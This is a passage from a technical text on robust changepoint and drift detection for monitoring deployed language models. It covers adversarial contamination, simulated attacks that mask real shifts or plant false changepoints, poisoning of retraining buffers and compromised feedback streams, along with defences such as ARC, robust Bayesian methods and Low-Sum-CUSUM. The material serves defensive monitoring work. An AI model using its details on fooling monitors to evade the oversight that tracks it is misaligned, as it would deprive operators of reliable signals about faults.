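The 2√ε limit is also a worst case over all distributions with the same variance, and in many streams an adversary can hide less. In the pass/fail example, σ is 0.4 and ε is 2.9%, so the limit would be a fall of almost 14 points. The adversary can actually hide a fall of only 3 points, because a pass/fail stream has no rare large readings to imitate.

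Tang and colleagues prove a version for online detectors. For any detector whose probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, if the shift is small enough, some choice of corrupted readings prevents the detector from ever raising an alarm with probability at least 1 − α. How small the shift must be depends on the tails of the readings. The threshold is of order √ε for readings that merely have finite variance, and close to ε, up to a logarithmic factor, for readings with light tails, such as a bell curve.

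Bounding the raw values is well worth doing at ε = 1%, where √ε is ten times as large as ε. If readings are bounded between 0 and 1, an adversary who controls randomly chosen readings cannot completely hide a shift larger than ε/(1 − ε), because the corrupted readings cannot move the average that far. A cap inside the detector does not provide this guarantee, because it takes effect only when a reading is far from the fitted level.

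These theorems concern the best possible detector, and real detectors may miss drift that it would catch. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (2024) shows that many commonly used drift detectors miss some kinds of drift.

### Two simulated attacks

Li and Yu simulated both of the adversary's aims, false changepoints and masking, in streams of 5,000 readings with bell-curve noise. They ran each setting 100 times and gave every detector the true noise scale. The detectors included:

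- PELT, which uses squared error
- the biweight method with K = 3σ, at the usual penalty of 2σ² ln n (17σ²) and at a higher one of 5σ² ln n (42.6σ²)
- a robust CUSUM test, applied repeatedly to random intervals of the record
- a sign test, which compares pairs of readings and uses only which of the two is larger
- Li and Yu's own method, ARC, which compares robust averages of neighbouring windows and takes the true ε as an input.

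To create a false changepoint, the corrupted readings were set to −3σ in the first half of the stream and +3σ in the second, while the true level stayed at 0. The table gives the number of runs, out of 100, in which each detector correctly reported no change.

| Detector | No corruption | 5% corrupted | 10% corrupted | 20% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PELT | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Biweight, usual penalty | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
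| Biweight, higher penalty | 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Robust CUSUM | 100 | 97 | 0 | 0 |
| Sign test | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ARC | 100 | 85 | 83 | 62 |

The biweight loss did no better than squared error here. The corrupted readings are 3σ from the true level, exactly at the cut-off. The best-fitting level in each half moves slightly towards them, bringing them inside the cut-off, where they count almost in full. With 5% of readings corrupted, splitting the stream in the middle lowers the total capped loss by about 86σ², twice the higher penalty.

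At the usual penalty, with 20% of the readings corrupted, the biweight method reported more than nine changepoints on average, although the attack had created only one. It probably fitted chance clusters of corrupted readings as separate short segments.

To succeed, the attack needs corrupted readings that either stay on one side of the level for a long time or make up a large share of the data. When Li and Yu made the corrupted readings switch sides every 500 readings instead of once in the middle, the biweight method with the higher penalty withstood a 5% share in 96 of 100 runs. But with a 20% share and a single switch, corrupted readings only 0.6 standard deviations from the level, none of which would have looked odd on its own, caused a false changepoint in 99 of 100 runs.

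In the masking runs, the true level rose halfway through, and the corrupted readings kept the overall average constant. The next table gives the number of runs in which each detector reported exactly one change.

| Detector | 10% corrupted, shift of 0.6σ | 10% corrupted, shift of 0.66σ | 20% corrupted, shift of 1.2σ | 20% corrupted, shift of 1.6σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PELT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Biweight, usual penalty | 2 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
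| Biweight, higher penalty | 0 | 100 | 1 | 98 |
| Robust CUSUM | 40 | 92 | 94 | 100 |
| Sign test | 91 | 84 | 68 | 84 |
| ARC | 36 | 93 | 47 | 97 |

With the higher penalty, the biweight method missed the change every time at a shift of 0.6σ and found it every time at 0.66σ. The larger shift mattered mainly because the corrupted readings moved with it, from 3σ away from the true level, again at the cut-off, to 3.3σ. Beyond the cut-off, the fit with the lowest total loss keeps to the true level and takes the capped loss for each corrupted reading, which makes the change easy to detect. The method therefore either resists the corrupted readings or fails completely, depending on how far they are from the true level relative to K. An operator should keep K private and should not rely on a test that tried only one size of outlier.

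No detector did well against both attacks in every setting. The sign test was best at finding the smallest masked shift, but it reported a false changepoint in every contaminated run in the first table. ARC was best at avoiding false changepoints but missed the masked shift of 0.6σ in many runs. That shift is below the worst-case limit of 0.63σ for a 10% share, but the sign test could find it because the noise had light tails, which made it harder for the adversary to hide the shift than in the worst case.

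Coordination among the outliers matters more than their number. Li and Yu also tested a 20% share of extreme outliers from a single distribution, in streams of 3,000 readings with three real changes. The biweight method with the higher penalty reported exactly three changes in every run, while PELT reported 82 on average. *Robust Outlier Detection and Low-Latency Concept Drift Adaptation for Data Stream Regression* (2025) found that the precision of standard drift detectors, which lack such protection, falls as the share of outliers rises, even with no adversary involved.

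### Air quality in Beijing and the borehole record

Li and Yu also attacked a real series, the daily index of fine-particle pollution in Beijing from April 2017 to February 2021. On the original data, the biweight method, the robust CUSUM and a version of ARC that estimates ε for itself all found two changepoints. (For the biweight method, this leaves out a third near the end of the record, which Li and Yu considered spurious.)

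They then corrupted 150 readings, about a tenth of the total. They set 100 readings, chosen at random from the first 1,000 days, to three times the series' median absolute deviation, and 50 from the remaining 400 or so days to half the median absolute deviation.

The biweight method and the robust CUSUM now missed both of the original changepoints and reported a false one in January 2020, where the corrupted value changed. Li and Yu tried the biweight method with three penalties, and it reported the false changepoint with all of them. The self-tuning version of ARC splits the data at random, so they ran it 1,000 times. It found only the two original changepoints in 753 runs, and in another 126 it found both but also reported the false one.

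The experiment tested one attack on one series, and the attack was designed by the people who developed the best-performing method. The true changepoints in the Beijing air data are also unknown, so the experiment measures only whether the attack changed each method's original result. Still, it shows that an attack on real data can mask real changes and create a false one at the same time.

The borehole record from the previous section has only a few isolated outliers, and the robust methods gave very similar results on it. An operator who compared them only on such records would have no reason to prefer one over another, and would learn nothing about how they behave under attack.

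### When an alarm triggers retraining

A false alarm does more damage if the system responds by learning from recent data. Researchers who study data streams call a lasting change "concept drift", and many of their systems retrain a classifier automatically when a detector reports it. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) describes adversarial drift as change that depends on the deployed classifier and aims to subvert it.

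Korycki and Krawczyk describe how a typical system of this kind works:

1. The detector issues a warning when the stream starts to look different.
2. The system stores the newest examples in a buffer and trains a replacement classifier on them in the background.
3. If the difference grows, the detector reports drift and the replacement takes over.

If planted examples caused the alarm, they are also in the buffer, so the new classifier has learned from them. A cap inside the detector does not prevent this, because it limits only how much a reading can affect the alarm.

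Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish between poisoning that corrupts individual examples, for instance by mislabelling them, and poisoning that plants groups of examples that together look like a coherent new pattern. They consider isolated corruption unlikely to cause a false alarm, but it can slow the response to real drift. Coherent groups can cause false alarms as well as slow the response, and they pass through filters that look for outliers. Planted examples also waste money in systems that pay experts to label examples. They look new and informative, so the system sends them for labelling and pays even if the expert recognises them as fakes.

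To measure the damage, they ran five standard detectors on 12 streams of one million to ten million examples each. In one experiment, they gave 5% to 25% of the examples a wrong label at random. In the other, they inserted 10 to 100 false patterns of 250 examples each. At the higher rates of wrong labels, the classifier's accuracy often approached that of guessing.

The false patterns did more harm than the wrong labels, with far fewer examples. A hundred false patterns contain 25,000 examples, at most 2.5% of any stream. On Korycki and Krawczyk's robustness score, the standard detector with the best average rank averaged 0.66 across the streams with wrong labels and 0.46 across those with false patterns. Their own detector, a small neural network that gives suspicious examples less weight, averaged 0.82 and 0.75. The scores are useful mainly for ranking, because the paper defines the measure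 as a loss but treats higher values as better. Wrong labels also harm the classifier directly, so the detectors are not responsible for the whole decline.

Unnecessary retraining does much less harm when the recent data are clean. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) compared policies for responding to alarms with no adversary present. When the mix of inputs had shifted but the correct answers had not, retraining used 2,000 labelled examples and raised accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%. When the rule connecting inputs to answers had changed, retraining raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2% in one group of streams. Switching off retraining altogether would therefore sacrifice a lot of accuracy after a real change, and the main danger is the data the system learns from after a false alarm.

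An alarm is little evidence of whether the data are safe to learn from. EDDM, a standard detector that Korycki and Krawczyk also tested, raised false alarms on unchanged streams at every setting Oda tried. *Online AutoML* (2026), a study of poisoning attacks on the monitoring of networked devices, found no clear overlap between EDDM's alarms and the examples whose labels an attacker had flipped, so an operator could not have used those alarms to decide which examples to remove.

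For a deployed language model, a rollback is a safer automatic response than retraining. It restores a version that staff have already examined and uses none of the recent data, so a false alarm causes an interruption and perhaps the loss of a useful update. If the model needs retraining after an alarm, staff should check a sample of the new data first, and the replacement should pass the private tests before it is deployed.

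## Detectors designed for a known share of corrupted readings

The biweight detector has no setting for how many readings an adversary controls. Li and Yu's own method, ARC, raises its threshold as the share of corrupted readings, ε, grows. An online method that Tang and colleagues published in June 2026 does the same. Both methods compare robust means, which a limited share of corrupted readings can shift only by a bounded amount.

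### A robust mean on each side of a window

ARC works on a complete record. Given a window length h, it has three steps:

1. At each position j, calculate a robust mean of the h readings up to j and another of the h readings after j. Record the distance D(j) between them.
2. Keep j as a candidate if D(j) is the largest value within 4h readings on either side. A real change raises D at many neighbouring positions, and this step prevents ARC from reporting it more than once.
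3. Report every candidate for which D(j) exceeds a threshold λ.

The robust mean is an estimator called RUME. It splits the readings in a window into two random halves. It finds the shortest interval that contains a share of roughly 1 − ε of the readings in one half, then averages the readings from the other half that fall inside that interval. Corrupted readings far from the rest fall outside and have no effect. Those that remain are close to the ordinary readings, so they cannot shift the average far, and the threshold has to be large enough to cover that shift. In their simulations, Li and Yu set the threshold λ to the larger of 0.6σ and 8εσ, which gives 0.6σ at a contamination share of 5%, 0.8σ at 10% and 1.6σ at 20%.

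The operator therefore has to supply the window length, the noise scale and the contamination share. Li and Yu recommend a window of 10 to 30 times ln n, which is 85 to 256 for their streams of 5,000 readings. They used 170.

They prove that ARC almost certainly finds the right number of changepoints in a long record, each to within 2h readings, if three conditions hold. The shift must exceed a constant times σ√ε, which matches the worst-case limit on any detector apart from the constant. It must also exceed a constant times σ√(ln n / h), so that noise within a window does not hide it. And every segment must be longer than 8h. With h = 170 and hourly readings, segments must last more than about eight weeks, and ARC locates each changepoint to within about two weeks. If the true level never changes, ARC almost certainly reports nothing, whatever values the corrupted readings take. The guarantee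 holds for contamination shares approaching 25% if the shift is large enough.

Li and Yu also found that, in practice, the rival methods located changepoints more precisely than ARC whenever they detected the right number. Li and Yu attribute much of ARC's variability to the random split.

The running time is of order nh ln h, well below the worst case for the biweight loss, though the biweight algorithm is also fast in practice.

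Bhatt and colleagues object that the random split can hide a real change, depending on which readings end up in which half. Their alternative, RC-Cat, keeps the sliding windows and local maxima but uses every reading. It divides each reading by a scale a, passes the result through a curve that flattens at ln 2 for values of 1 or more, averages the results and multiplies by a. For a window of 170 readings with a mean square of 1 and up to 5% corrupted, their formula for 99% confidence gives a = 2.2. No reading then counts for more than about 1.5, and the estimate lies within 0.45 of the true mean. The running time grows as n times the window length, and in their experiments RC-Cat was faster than ARC and detected changes better. RC-Cat needs an upper limit on the mean square of the ordinary readings. The mean square depends on the level of the readings as well as their spread, so the operator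 should subtract a baseline level first.

### An online version

ARC cannot report a change until it has filled a window with readings taken after the change, which takes about a week if the window holds 170 hourly readings. The method of Tang and colleagues can raise an alarm sooner because it tries every window length. After reading t, it compares the first s readings of the stream with the last s, for every s up to t/2, and raises an alarm if any difference exceeds the threshold for that length.

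It compares medians when the windows are short and RUME estimates when they are long. RUME needs a fairly large sample to be reliable, and the method switches to it at

20 ln[3(t³ − t)/(8α)] readings,

where α is the false-alarm probability the operator will accept. For α = 5%, the switch comes at 585 readings after a year of hourly monitoring. Medians work with far fewer readings, but their threshold never falls below a fixed multiple of the noise scale, so they detect only large shifts.

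The cube of t appears because the method has to divide α among an unlimited number of comparisons. It makes about t/2 comparisons at time t and gives each a share of α proportional to 1/t³, so the shares add up to no more than α over an infinite stream. The thresholds depend on each share only through its logarithm, so they rise slowly.

The probability of ever raising a false alarm is then at most α, however long the monitor runs and whatever values the adversary chooses. This guarantee requires independent readings, a known type of tail for the ordinary readings, and a contamination share below 9%.

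### Four regimes of delay

The shortest delay any online detector can achieve under this kind of contamination depends on the size of the shift. Tang and colleagues find four regimes, and their method achieves the shortest possible delay in each, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

Very small shifts go undetected, either because corrupted readings can cancel them or because too few readings precede the change. If Δ readings precede it, κ²Δ must exceed some multiple of σ², so halving the shift κ quadruples the number of earlier readings needed. For moderate shifts, the detection delay is proportional to 1/κ², as for a CUSUM, and contamination does not change its order of magnitude.

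For shifts larger than roughly the noise scale, the delay depends on how often ordinary readings are extreme. If their tails decay exponentially, as in the Laplace distribution, doubling the shift only halves the delay. With heavier, polynomial tails, the delay falls as 1/ln κ, where κ is the size of the shift, so a larger shift shortens it very little. For very large shifts, the delay stops falling because the detector must wait until the probability of a run of corrupted readings is negligible, however extreme the readings are. A run of m corrupted readings has a probability of about εᵐ, so the number of readings needed is proportional to 1/ln(1/ε).

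The following example delays are for Laplace noise, a contamination share of 1%, 1,000 readings before the change and α = 5%, with all the unknown constants set to 1.

| Shift, in units of the noise scale | What limits detection | Delay in readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Corrupted readings can cancel the shift | No guarantee of detection |
| 0.1 | Ordinary noise | 990 |
| 0.5 | Ordinary noise | 40 |
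| 1 | Ordinary noise | 10 |
| 2 | Tails of the ordinary readings | 5 |
| 4.6 or more | Contamination share | 2.2 |

Only the ratios mean much, because the real constants are larger. The method's rule for medians shows how much larger they are. It ignores any window so short that corrupted readings could fill most of it by chance. After a year of hourly readings, with α = 5%, the shortest usable window is 21 readings if ε is 1%, 46 if it is 5% and 72 if it is 8%. A median moves once about half its window comes from the new level, so even an enormous shift takes about 11, 23 or 36 readings to detect, respectively. R-FOCuS, with a cut-off of 3σ and a threshold of 18.2σ², detects such a shift in three readings, though its false-alarm target is less strict.

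### What the simulations tested

Tang and colleagues simulated streams of 2,400 readings in which the level rose after reading 600. The ordinary readings followed either a Laplace distribution or a very heavy-tailed t-distribution with 2.1 degrees of freedom, both with a standard deviation of 4.6. One reading in ten came from a normal distribution centred on the old level with a standard deviation of 10. They ran 2,000 streams for each shift size and allowed a false-alarm probability of 20%.

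All four regimes appeared. Shifts of up to 0.03σ with Laplace noise, and up to 0.01σ with the t-distribution, produced no more alarms than an unchanged stream. As the shift grew, the delay first fell at about the inverse-square rate or somewhat faster, then as 1/κ for Laplace noise and 1/ln κ for the t-distribution. It levelled off for shifts well above one standard deviation.

These results support the theory on detection delay but provide little evidence about resistance to attack. The outliers had the same distribution before and after the change, were typically only about twice as far from the level as ordinary readings, and were not coordinated to hide the change or imitate one. Their 10% share was also just above the 9% that the theorem allows. Because the theoretical thresholds are too cautious for practical use, Tang and colleagues replaced the constants in them with values calibrated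 on unchanged streams. An operator who does the same controls false alarms for the kind of outliers used in the calibration, but gives up the guarantee against every other kind.

The computation needed for each update grows with the length of the stream. After a year of hourly readings, a program that recalculated every comparison from scratch would process about ten million values at each update, counting repeats. This is easy to do once an hour but impossible a thousand times a second. Tang and colleagues list updates that need less computation as an open problem.

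### Robust Bayesian detection

Bayesian detectors do not require ε, so they suit an operator who cannot estimate it. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) gives the standard algorithm. After each reading, it updates the probability of each possible number of readings since the last changepoint. These probabilities might show, for example, a 90% chance that the level changed within the last ten readings. The operator decides what probability justifies an alarm.

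The update depends on how well each hypothesis predicted the new reading. Suppose the current level is 0, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, changepoints come once in 100 readings on average, and new levels scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 10. The odds in favour of a changepoint at the next reading are then

(1/99) × (density of the reading if a new segment has begun) / (density if the old one continues).

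For a reading at 6, the same distance as the 520-word batch, the odds are about 55,000 to 1 in favour, so the ordinary algorithm is as vulnerable to a spike as squared error.

Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2018), in *Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences*, replace each density f in this ratio by

exp{ f^β/β − (1/(1 + β)) ∫ f^(1+β) }.

(This β is a robustness setting, unrelated to the penalty.) As β approaches 0, the method approaches the ordinary one. For larger β, the expression stays above a positive floor even when f is almost 0, so the evidence from any one reading against the current segment is limited. With β = 0.15, a reading at 6 gives odds of about 2 to 1 against a changepoint, and no single reading of any size can raise the odds above 0.6 to 1 in favour. A second reading at 6 raises them to about 80 to 1 in favour. In this example,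 the method behaves like a biweight detector with a minimum segment length of between one and two readings.

Knoblauch and colleagues prove the corresponding result for regression models, that under suitable settings a single outlier never makes a changepoint the more probable explanation. They also show that a noise model with heavier tails barely helps, because it makes an extreme reading more probable under both the old segment and a new one, so the ratio of the two probabilities hardly changes. On real data, their method reduced the share of reported changepoints that were false from over 90% to zero. The method is slow because it has to fit an approximation for each possible segment age after every reading.

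*Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch, 2023) avoids this computation by using a different loss. The method estimates each segment's level and spread by matching the slope of the log-density instead of the density, and gives distant readings less weight. For a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a reading at distance d from the typical level gets a weight of 1/(1 + d²), so a reading at distance 6 gets a weight of 1/37. The updates then reduce to exact additions and multiplications. The program keeps only the 50 most probable segment ages, so the computation per reading stays constant. It ran more than ten times as fast as the earlier robust method.

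Altamirano and colleagues prove that a tiny share of contamination, whatever its value, has a bounded effect on what the method infers about a segment's level and spread. The proof does not cover the probability of a changepoint, and the evidence for that is experimental. In ten simulated streams of 600 readings, with 2% outliers and six changepoints, 91% of the changepoints the method reported were real, compared with 60% for the ordinary method. The robust method found 88% of the real changepoints and the ordinary method found 83%. The average delay was 1.6 readings for the robust method and 1.1 for the ordinary one. They conclude that robustness causes no delay, but ten streams are too few to rule out a small one.

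They also ran both methods on minute-by-minute values of the Dow Jones index from the day in April 2013 when a hacked news account reported explosions at the White House. The index fell 150 points and recovered almost immediately. The ordinary method flagged three changepoints, while the robust one flagged none. On the borehole record, the two robust methods agreed almost exactly.

The weights depend on an estimate of the typical level and spread. Altamirano and colleagues computed it from the whole data set, including later readings that a live monitor would not yet have, though they report that the choice matters little. The method also sets its learning speed from the opening readings, which it assumes are mostly clean, so it needs a baseline protected from corruption. Neither robust method comes with a false-alarm rate or a proof that it withstands coordinated outliers. In the example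 above, two matching readings were enough to trigger a changepoint.

### Several streams, some of them compromised

An adversary may control one source of readings completely and have no access to others. For instance, a campaign could supply most of the user feedback without affecting the private tests. No detector can recover the truth from the feedback alone, but a detector can compare the feedback with other sources.

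Fellouris, Bayraktar and Lai (2016), in *Efficient Byzantine Sequential Change Detection*, assume K streams, of which an adversary controls at most M. The adversary knows when the real change happens, sees all the honest readings as they arrive, and can send anything. The procedure they recommend, Low-Sum-CUSUM, works as follows:

1. Run Page's CUSUM on each stream.
2. After each round of readings, discard the M largest sums.
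3. Add up the rest, and raise an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a detector monitors five streams, at most one of which is compromised (M = 1), and drops the largest of the five sums before adding the rest. After a real change, the four uncompromised streams have sums of 3, 4, 4 and 5. If the adversary pushes the fifth sum to 40, the detector drops it and the total is 16. The adversary can best hide the change by holding the fifth sum at 0. The detector then drops the 5, and the total is 11. The adversary can therefore delay an alarm but cannot cause one alone. If no stream is compromised, the same rule ignores a spike in any single stream.

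If the change appears in B honest streams, the worst-case delay is roughly

ln(average run length) / [(B − M) · κ²/(2σ²)].

The number of honest streams that show the change must therefore exceed the number the adversary may control. For a shift of one standard deviation and an average run length of 10,000, the formula gives 6 readings if all four honest streams change and 18 if only two do. If only one does, the adversary can prevent timely detection. The formula holds in the limit of very rare false alarms and underestimates the delay here. A threshold of 16.8 is enough to guarantee that average run length, by the bound Fellouris and colleagues use in their proof. Reaching that threshold would take about 11 readings if all four honest streams changed.

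A simpler rule raises an alarm once M + 1 different streams have crossed a common threshold, even at different times. Fellouris and colleagues prove that this rule beats Low-Sum-CUSUM when the honest streams outnumber the compromised ones by exactly one, and their simulation with three honest streams and two compromised ones shows the same result. With five honest streams and one compromised, Low-Sum-CUSUM was better.

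For a deployed model, protecting against one compromised stream therefore takes at least three streams, all of which must respond to the fault, because if only two are available and they disagree, the rule cannot identify the compromised one. The theory also assumes that uncompromised streams are independent and that the operator knows their distributions before and after the change. Response length, latency and live scores from the same conversations are not independent, and one group of users could corrupt all three. If every stream contains some bad readings, all K streams count as compromised, however small the share. An operator who expects both compromised streams and scattered bad readings could clip the readings in each CUSUM before combining the sums.

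Tang and colleagues also consider the case where corrupted rounds are rare but can affect every stream at once. Their multi-stream detector tests whether the streams' levels, taken together, have shifted. With ten streams and 1% of rounds corrupted, it detected a combined shift of half a standard deviation at least 90% of the time.

### What happens if ε is wrong

ARC and the online method both need a value for ε, which nobody can estimate from the readings without assumptions about the outliers. The self-tuning version of ARC avoids this problem only by assuming that the ordinary readings follow a bell curve. The London air-quality record from 2014 to 2021 contains many extreme values, which could be corruption or heavy tails. With ε set to 1%, ARC often found a changepoint early in this record that the self-tuning version tended to leave out. Li and Yu cannot say which version is right,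 because the true changepoints are unknown.

Overestimating the share of corrupted readings makes the detector less sensitive. If the true share is 5% and the operator assumes 20%, ARC's threshold rises from 0.6σ to 1.6σ, and it will miss most shifts between those two sizes.

Underestimating the share of corrupted readings removes the protection. Suppose 10% of readings are corrupted and the operator assumes 1%. RUME then finds the shortest interval containing 99% of the readings, which must include at least nine-tenths of the corrupted ones. If these lie at −5σ in one window and 5σ in the next, the two estimates differ by about 0.9σ, well above the threshold of 0.6σ, even without a real change. If the operator had assumed 10%, the interval would have excluded the corrupted readings.

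Deriving ε from the sampling rules is safer than estimating it from the data. If a monitor scores 500 conversations a day and accepts one per account, 25 hostile accounts can corrupt at most 5% of them. With batching, ε is the share of batches that contain a corrupt response. If 1% of responses are corrupt at random, about 9.6% of ten-response batches are affected, which exceeds the online method's 9% limit.

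### Comparing the detectors

| Detector | Contamination tolerated | Inputs | Guarantee | Delay | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biweight (R-FPOP, R-FOCuS) | Isolated outliers of any size | σ, K, penalty or threshold | Finds the changepoints in a long record if outliers are random; none for live alarms | At least the minimum segment length | Low in practice; worst case n³ offline |
| ARC | A share ε below 25%, coordinated values allowed | σ, ε, window h, threshold | Right number of changepoints, each within 2h | Offline; at least h readings | nh ln h |
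| Tang and colleagues | A share ε below 9%, coordinated values allowed | ε, type of tail, α | Probability of any false alarm at most α | Four regimes; at least 11 readings in the example with ε = 1% | Grows with every reading |
| Robust Bayesian | Isolated outliers | Noise model, prior, robustness setting | Limited effect of one outlier or a tiny share; no false-alarm rate | 1.6 readings in one simulation | Constant per reading in the faster version |
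| Low-Sum-CUSUM | M wholly compromised streams | M, distributions before and after | Chosen average run length against any strategy | Inversely proportional to B − M | K short updates per round |

ARC or the online method is worth using despite its drawbacks when outsiders can supply several per cent of the readings, the values can vary widely, and the shift that matters is well above σ√ε. Response lengths and tool-call counts from live traffic fit this description. Since ARC is slow to report changes but needs little computation, an operator could keep R-FOCuS for live alarms and run ARC every night on the stored record. A changepoint that only R-FOCuS reports may be caused by coordinated outliers, but it may also be too recent or too small for ARC to detect.

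RUME doesn't improve detection on pass/fail results. At a pass rate of 80%, any interval containing 95% of the readings must include both 0 and 1, so RUME is the same as an ordinary average. An operator can get the same protection by comparing plain pass rates and raising the threshold by the amount an adversary could shift those rates. On private test prompts, where staff control every reading, the biweight detector or a plain CUSUM is enough.

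## When readings are not independent

Successive readings from a deployed model often depend on one another, but most of the probability guarantees described so far assume independence. If a high reading makes the next one likely to be high too, normal readings stay away from the baseline for a while, which looks like a lasting shift. A threshold designed for independent readings then produces too many false alarms.

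### Where the dependence comes from

Suppose people send longer documents during working hours, so that batches on the response-length monitor average 420 words by day and 380 at night, with a standard deviation of 20 around each level. By evening, twelve readings in a row have averaged one standard deviation above the long-run level. Placing a changepoint that morning would reduce R-FOCuS's total loss by about 12σ². That is two-thirds of the 18.2σ² threshold the operator chose for one false alarm a year, so ordinary noise could trigger an alarm by adding about 6σ².

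Repeated users create dependence within a batch. If 50 responses go to ten people, five each, and two responses to the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the batch average is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large as it would be with 50 different people. An estimate of σ from whole batches includes this increase, but the formula √(mp(1 − p)) for counts does not. If the same people return an hour later, their habits also make consecutive batches dependent.

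Private tests can have the same problem. An operator who rotates through 24 sets of questions, one an hour, will see a daily cycle in the scores because some sets are harder. Within a conversation, a wrong answer stays in the transcript and can mislead the model in later turns. If the product keeps notes about its users, it can carry the mistake into their next conversation. An adversary who watches for a rollback and then changes tactics makes the corrupted readings depend on earlier ones, even if the model's responses are independent.

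Regular patterns are the easiest to deal with. Before running the detector, the operator can subtract the baseline average for the same hour of the week or the same set of questions. The operator should do this before estimating autocorrelation, because a daily cycle makes neighbouring readings look strongly correlated even though it cancels out over whole days. A correction based on that correlation would raise the threshold unnecessarily.

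### Which guarantees survive

The limits on individual readings still hold when readings are dependent, because they apply to any sequence of numbers. A spike adds at most K² to the biweight cost, and every segment must contain more than β/K² readings. But dependence undermines Fearnhead and Rigaill's consistency theorem, Tang and colleagues' bound on the chance of a false alarm, and the proofs that the CUSUM is the fastest detector, because these are claims about probability.

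Almost all methods for detecting changes in level assume independent noise, as Romano, Rigaill and colleagues (2020) observe in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise*, an earlier paper by members of the R-FOCuS team. Squared error can still locate changes in dependent data. Chakar, Lebarbier and colleagues (2014), in *A robust approach for estimating change-points in the mean of an AR(1)*, cite proofs that it finds the right positions in long records under very mild conditions on the dependence, if the number of changes is known. The difficulty is deciding how many changes there are, which a live monitor must do because it has to tell one change from none.

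### The arithmetic of first-order autocorrelation

In the simplest model of dependence, each reading's deviation from the level, eₜ, is a fraction φ of the previous deviation plus fresh noise:

eₜ = φeₜ₋₁ + νₜ, with 0 ≤ φ < 1.

Two readings k steps apart then have a correlation of φᵏ. If σ² is the variance of a single reading, the average of n readings has the variance

(σ²/n) × [1 + 2(1 − 1/n)φ + 2(1 − 2/n)φ² + …].

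As the stretch gets longer, the bracket approaches 1 + 2(φ + φ² + …), which equals (1 + φ)/(1 − φ). At φ = 0.5, the average of a long stretch has about three times the variance it would have if the readings were independent.

Estimating the noise from successive differences makes matters worse. The difference between neighbouring readings has a variance of 2(1 − φ)σ², because they tend to move together. The usual method halves this figure and gets (1 − φ)σ², which is too low. A penalty proportional to that estimate is too small by a factor of

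(1 + φ)/(1 − φ)².

The last column of the table gives the chance that one comparison between two long stretches at the same level exceeds a threshold of 18.2 times the estimated σ² under squared error. The biweight loss is close to squared error when differences are small.

| φ | Variance of long averages multiplied by | σ² estimated from differences, multiplied by | Penalty too small by a factor of | Chance of a false difference |
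|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.002% |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 6 | 8% |
| 0.8 | 9 | 0.2 | 45 | 52% |

The low estimate also lowers the cut-off. At φ = 0.8, three estimated standard deviations equal only 1.3 true ones, so the detector treats almost a fifth of ordinary readings as outliers.

Taking the median absolute deviation of the readings themselves avoids the second error, so the penalty is too small by a factor of 3 or 9 instead of 6 or 45. This estimate is safe only if the level stayed constant throughout the baseline.

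### What a higher threshold costs

The obvious remedy is to multiply the threshold by (1 + φ)/(1 − φ). If the cap stays at 9σ² (K = 3σ), this higher threshold means the detector needs more readings near the new level before it can raise an alarm.

| φ | Threshold | Fewest readings that can cause an alarm | Delay after a very large shift | Delay after a shift of 1σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.2σ² | 3 | 3 | 19 |
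| 0.5 | 54.6σ² | 7 | 7 | 58 |
| 0.8 | 164σ² | 19 | 21 | 173 |

With hourly readings and φ = 0.8, even a catastrophic fault goes unreported for most of a day. The formula is somewhat cautious for short stretches. At φ = 0.5, the average of seven readings has 2.4 times the variance it would have if they were independent, while the formula gives three times. Replaying blocks of clean readings gives a better threshold, as long as the blocks are much longer than the dependence lasts. At φ = 0.8, the correlation takes 14 hourly readings to fall below 5%, so blocks should cover several days.

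Raising the cap along with the threshold would restore the short delay. Multiplying both by nine at φ = 0.8 would set K at 9σ, and three readings could again cause an alarm. But three matching outliers could then cause a false alarm, and outliers also tend to come in runs.

The crashing script from the earlier example, which returns zero for 1% of readings, produces three zeros in a row about once in a million readings if its failures are independent. Suppose instead that each failure has a 0.8 probability of being followed by another. Failures then come in bursts that last five readings on average, and a new burst starts about every 500 readings. Of these bursts, 64% last for at least three readings, 26% for at least seven and 1.8% for at least 19. On an hourly monitor, the three thresholds in the table would give a false alarm about once a month, once every 11 weeks and once every three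 years.

To keep such alarms to one a year, the detector would have to wait for 14 matching readings, but it would then miss a real 13-hour fault. The operator therefore needs a separate check that the script is working, and should record a crash as a missing reading, not as a zero.

Another option is to average each day's 24 hourly readings. This removes any daily cycle and, at φ = 0.8, lowers the correlation between successive averages to about 0.11, but an alarm then takes at least two days.

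### Estimating φ before looking for changes

An ordinary estimate of φ goes wrong if the level shifts during the baseline, because readings on the same side of a shift resemble one another. Chakar and colleagues avoid this by comparing differences at two distances:

φ̂ = (median of |yₜ₊₂ − yₜ|)² / (median of |yₜ₊₁ − yₜ|)² − 1.

Differences between readings two steps apart have variance 2(1 − φ²)σ², and differences between neighbours have variance 2(1 − φ)σ², so their ratio is 1 + φ. A level shift affects only one difference between neighbours and two of the two-step differences, so it barely moves either median. Chakar and colleagues prove that the error of this estimate of φ shrinks as 1/√n, even if the record contains changes.

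Chakar and colleagues then replace each reading yₜ with yₜ − φ̂yₜ₋₁, which removes most of the dependence, and segment the result using squared error. If φ = 0.5 and the level jumps from 0 to 6, the new series, ignoring noise, runs 0, 6, 3, 3, 3. The first reading after the jump stands out, so the method often reports a second changepoint directly after the real one. They therefore delete segments that contain only one reading.

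*A robust approach for estimating change-points in the mean of an AR(p)* (Chakar, 2019) extends the method to readings that depend on several earlier ones and gives a criterion for choosing how many. The extra changepoints can then appear up to that many readings after the real one.

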